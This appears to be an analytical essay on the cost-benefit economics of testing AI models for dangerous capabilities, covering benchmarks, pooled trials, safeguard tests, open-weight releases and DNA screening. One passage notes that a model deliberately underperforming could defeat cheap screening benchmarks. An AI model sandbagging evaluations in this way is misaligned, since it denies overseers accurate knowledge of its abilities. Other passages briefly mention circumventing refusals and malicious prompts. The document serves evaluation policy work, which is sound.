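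A test that can't change one decision may still change another. At $100 billion, with safeguards already on, the developer might be deciding whether to withhold the model. If withholding it would cost $1 billion more than releasing it with safeguards, the test would be worth about $456 million. At $1 billion, the test would be useful if the safeguards were cheaper. With a narrow filter that cost $40 million, for example, the test would be worth about $18 million, enough to pay for any of the three tests but not for the delay.

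Developers may not start with the better policy. If a developer facing a $100 billion loss would otherwise release its model without safeguards, the test would be worth about $2.2 billion, which is a good reason to test a reluctant developer's model. But putting safeguards on every such model would save $3.5 billion, so a regulator with the power to require them would do better to do so regardless of the test result.

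### Cheap tests first

EU regulators already have to weigh what a test reveals against the burden it imposes, because EU law requires their measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with less demanding tests and escalating if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. It also suggests giving less weight to constraints that a company has imposed on itself. By that standard, a developer that announced a tight launch date couldn't count the whole delay past that date as a burden of testing.

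One example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A benchmark called HonestCyberEval gives the model the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed against real software, but passing is only weak evidence that a model could. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk.

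Running a benchmark before the full test saves money mostly by avoiding delays and false alarms. Suppose a $0.4 million benchmark flags 95 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones, and the developer runs the full test from the worked example only on flagged models, or about half the time. If the two tests err independently, the net benefit rises from $120 million to about $153 million. The developer saves $25 million on testing and delay and $19 million on unnecessary safeguards, but loses about $10 million because the benchmark misses 5 percent of dangerous models.

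The benchmark is not worth using if it misses more than about a fifth of dangerous models, and a model that deliberately underperforms could push the miss rate that high. Screening also saves nothing if it flags every model, which is a risk in biology, where AI now outperforms experts on most benchmarks. Cheap screening therefore seems more useful for smaller models, and for cyber skills where the tests are still hard, than for the biological skills of the most capable models.

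Developers also can't build an expensive test at short notice. If a developer waits for a worrying benchmark result before designing a trial that takes a year or more, the trial's result will come far too late. In Bova and colleagues' model, testers who make the opposite mistake, concentrating on severe dangers and neglecting those just past the threshold, notice a crossing about one period later on average. Testers should run the cheap tests first but start building the expensive ones before anyone needs them.

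Mougan and colleagues consider how to weigh information against burden an open problem. One possible answer is to calculate the value of information, which expresses both in dollars. But the result depends on an estimate of the added loss. As that estimate changed, the value of the same test rose from zero to $172 million and then fell back to zero.

### Pooled trials twice a year

METR's proposal for large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks on each model in between, fits these results well. Several developers can share one trial, and it doesn't have to delay anyone's release. People other than the developers can also use the result. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters who had predicted the Active Site trial gave a much narrower range of biological risk estimates after seeing its result and each other's answers.

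The cost of a trial does not justify limiting trials to two a year. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a dangerous model is released without protections, and that a trial would then prevent losses averaging $4.2 billion a year (the worked example's $7.5 billion, reduced to account for missed dangers and ignored results). With a trial every six months, the developer would learn of the danger about three months late on average, for an expected loss of $53 million a year. Running four trials a year would halve that loss and add only $3.8 million in testing costs.

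Staff and time are tighter limits. Four eight-week trials would occupy a laboratory team for 32 weeks a year, not counting planning or analysis. METR expects trials to become more frequent and suggests that, if evidence were needed constantly, a continuous trial could keep recruiting people as new models appeared. But if most developers already use safeguards, waiting is less risky and two trials may be enough.

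Pooling means that if the shared trial misses a danger, every developer relying on it misses it too. The Active Site trial studied novices doing laboratory work, so it shows little about whether AI could help a team of experts design something new. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Some of the pooled money should probably go to piloting expert trials instead of repeating the novice one.

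Someone also has to run pooled evaluations. METR suggests that government institutes could run them, but ABC News reported in November that the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If the organiser keeps the results secret, other developers can't use them, and much of the benefit of pooling is lost.

### Another benchmark or a different kind of test

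A new benchmark is worth little if developers can predict its result from existing ones. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in models' scores on twelve benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks were equally related, any two would have a correlation of about 0.78, and eleven of them together would predict about three-quarters of the variation in the twelfth. Some of the remaining quarter would be noise.

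Most of those tests did not measure danger, and safety tests may overlap less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. If every pair correlated at that level, eleven benchmarks together would predict only about a sixth of the variation in scores on another. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark useful, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with other benchmarks.

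Overall scores can also make two tests look more alike than they are. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between overall scores on a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, but the two were easier to tell apart than most such pairs when compared question by question. Before paying for another benchmark, a developer could run a small sample of its questions on several older models and check whether the models' existing scores predict the results.

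### When the developer already assumes the danger

A developer that has put safeguards on a model because it might be dangerous gains little from confirming the danger, but may gain more from testing whether the safeguards work. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the safeguards remove only 40 percent of the added loss instead of 80 percent. If the added loss is $100 billion and the model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, weak safeguards would leave an extra $2 billion of expected loss. If repairs cost $50 million, a test that caught weak safeguards 70 percent of the time and wrongly failed good ones 10 percent of the time would be worth about $270 million. At the same added loss, the capability test was worth nothing for the safeguards decision.

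*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of these two kinds of test. The researchers showed why both matter by running them on four models that are now old. They measured capability with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

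| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Evaluators needed the compliance rates to distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the capability scores to distinguish o1 from the two less knowledgeable models. The difference in capability matters if someone steals a model or gets around its refusals, since a stolen o1 would be more useful to an attacker than a stolen Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to report both kinds of result. This is a fair objection to dropping capability tests altogether, because a developer needs to know roughly how dangerous the unprotected model is to decide how well to guard its files, even if the result won't affect the filters.

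Tests of safeguards also go out of date as attackers develop new methods. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) criticises testing that stops at release, and cites a security company's finding that attackers fed malicious prompts to AI tools used at more than 90 organisations in 2025. A developer that can still change its filters should spread its budget for testing them over the model's whole life.

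### Before a release that nobody can reverse

Testing before release is worth more for open-weight models because the developer can't add filters or withdraw the model later. Suppose a new model would be the most capable open-weight model for three months and would cause $25 billion in additional losses if it is dangerous. Withholding it for those months would cost $2 billion. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, a developer that can't test the model should release it. A test with the usual error rates would be worth about $490 million before release, enough to cover a delay costing $150 million. If the developer got the same result a day after release, it could only use it to warn people.

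The test should also account for how users will modify the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained copies of them to be as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this training improved their performance, especially in biology, but they still performed worse on average than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the most capable models could do.

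Other open-weight models are a better baseline than o3, because an attacker who couldn't get past o3's filters would have gained from an unfiltered model almost as good. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The comparison with those models supports OpenAI's decision better than the comparison with o3 does.

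*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and standard tests for those that equal them. That makes sense if attackers can easily misuse the closed models. If the closed models' safeguards work, the framework should lower its threshold for the most intensive testing to cover any model clearly more capable than the open-weight models already available. A model no better than those adds little risk, so an expensive test of it would probably be wasted.

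Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model can hurt defenders more than attackers. Sophisticated attackers can steal the model or find a substitute, the paper argues, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often can't. With the paper's baseline values, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute within a year, compared with 50 percent of defenders. A false alarm would then cost more than the $2 billion in the illustration, because it would also leave some software undefended.

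The baseline values are assumptions, and the objection depends on who the attackers are. Commey notes that casual attackers rarely find substitutes while access is restricted, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. Novices account for most of the added risk in Righetti's biological estimate, so the objection is weaker there than for cyberattacks by skilled groups. Commey also doesn't claim that release is generally better, since each of the model's four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, comes out best under some assumptions.

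### Spending the money on DNA screening or software fixes

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA, and the supplier can check the order and the customer. Two cost-benefit studies favour making these checks mandatory. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for an American mandate, reports that a British analysis found about £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates about €6 of avoided losses for every €1 spent.

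In the worked example, with an added loss of $10 billion, the test and its safeguards avert $224 million of expected loss. They cost $104 million including the delay, so each dollar averts about $2.20 of loss. Without the delay, each dollar would avert about $4.10. The figures for screening and AI testing are too uncertain to rank the two, because both rely on an estimated chance of a rare disaster and most of the inputs for the AI test are invented. But they do suggest that AI testing isn't obviously the better investment, even though a test costs so little.

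Screening works against attackers whichever AI model they use, including an open-weight one. Its benefits also grow faster than its coverage, because each supplier that starts screening leaves attackers with fewer places to buy, whereas each additional AI test usually adds less than the one before. RAND estimates that screening in Europe would bring benefits of €193 million a year under voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion if EU funding were tied to it and €4.6 billion under a mandate.

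But attackers need only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that about 20 percent of orders go unscreened. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). AI might also help attackers disguise their orders, and a capability test can check for this.

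More screening would make AI tests less valuable. If screening halved the added loss in the worked example to $5 billion, the test's net benefit would fall from $120 million to $8 million. A government that funds both from one biosecurity budget should therefore compare how much another dollar spent on each would reduce expected losses, given the protection the other already provides.

Cyber defence is harder to compare because nobody seems to have published a similar ratio for software patching. The initiative that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to secure critical software cost more than $100 million and found more than 10,000 flaws, or very roughly $10,000 a flaw. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that releasing a model that capable through a public interface would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Spending $100 million on fixes would break even if it prevented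 0.15 percent of one year's harm.

That threshold is easy to meet, so it doesn't show that fixing flaws is better than testing. The two also work together. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives a new model to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind while the defenders fix flaws. This policy was the best across the range of costs the paper examined, and its benefit depended on how far the new model was ahead of the attackers' model. Testing the new model against its predecessor measures that lead, and so shows whether a head start is worthwhile.

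### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays for the test and loses sales during the delay. Users wait longer for the new model and sometimes have legitimate requests blocked. Most of the benefit goes to the public, including people who never use AI. In Commey's model, a private developer maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it expects to bear.

Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the $10 billion loss and $50 million of the cost of safeguards, with users bearing the rest of the safeguard cost. If the developer would act on the result, the test is worth about $17 million to it and $172 million to society. It would pay $2 million for the test, but it would refuse a two-week delay that cost it $60 million in profit unless it expected to bear at least about 30 percent of the loss. Developers with these incentives would keep buying tests but give testers less time.

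Competition also discourages delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many companies, falling behind is a more pressing threat than being sued over a rare disaster. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so even strict liability wouldn't make it account for all of a $100 billion loss.

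Companies may test more than this calculation suggests, partly because a visible failure can drive customers away. Using a theoretical model, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that companies building products on a large language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with each other. But the company supplying the model, which is usually the one running dangerous capability tests, may invest too little because others receive part of the benefit.

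Outside testers can correct some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls developers structurally incapable of ensuring safety by testing their own models. That seems too strong, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. But an outside tester doesn't lose sales when a release is late.

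Mandatory insurance could also help, because insurers would have their own money at stake and could insist on minimum precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cautions that the outcome would depend heavily on liability law and how the requirement was designed. Insurers would also have to guess the probability of a catastrophe.

DNA suppliers face the same problem. The American screening policy of 5 November 2026 applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Such a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

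A shared testing period for AI developers would work similarly. If every developer had to allow two weeks, none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests, and the private cost of the delay would fall towards its cost to society. Developers not covered by the rule could still gain an advantage, and many of the leading open-weight developers are in China. A fixed period would also delay models that a cheap benchmark could have cleared in a day, so it would cost less to require the full period only for models that failed the benchmark.
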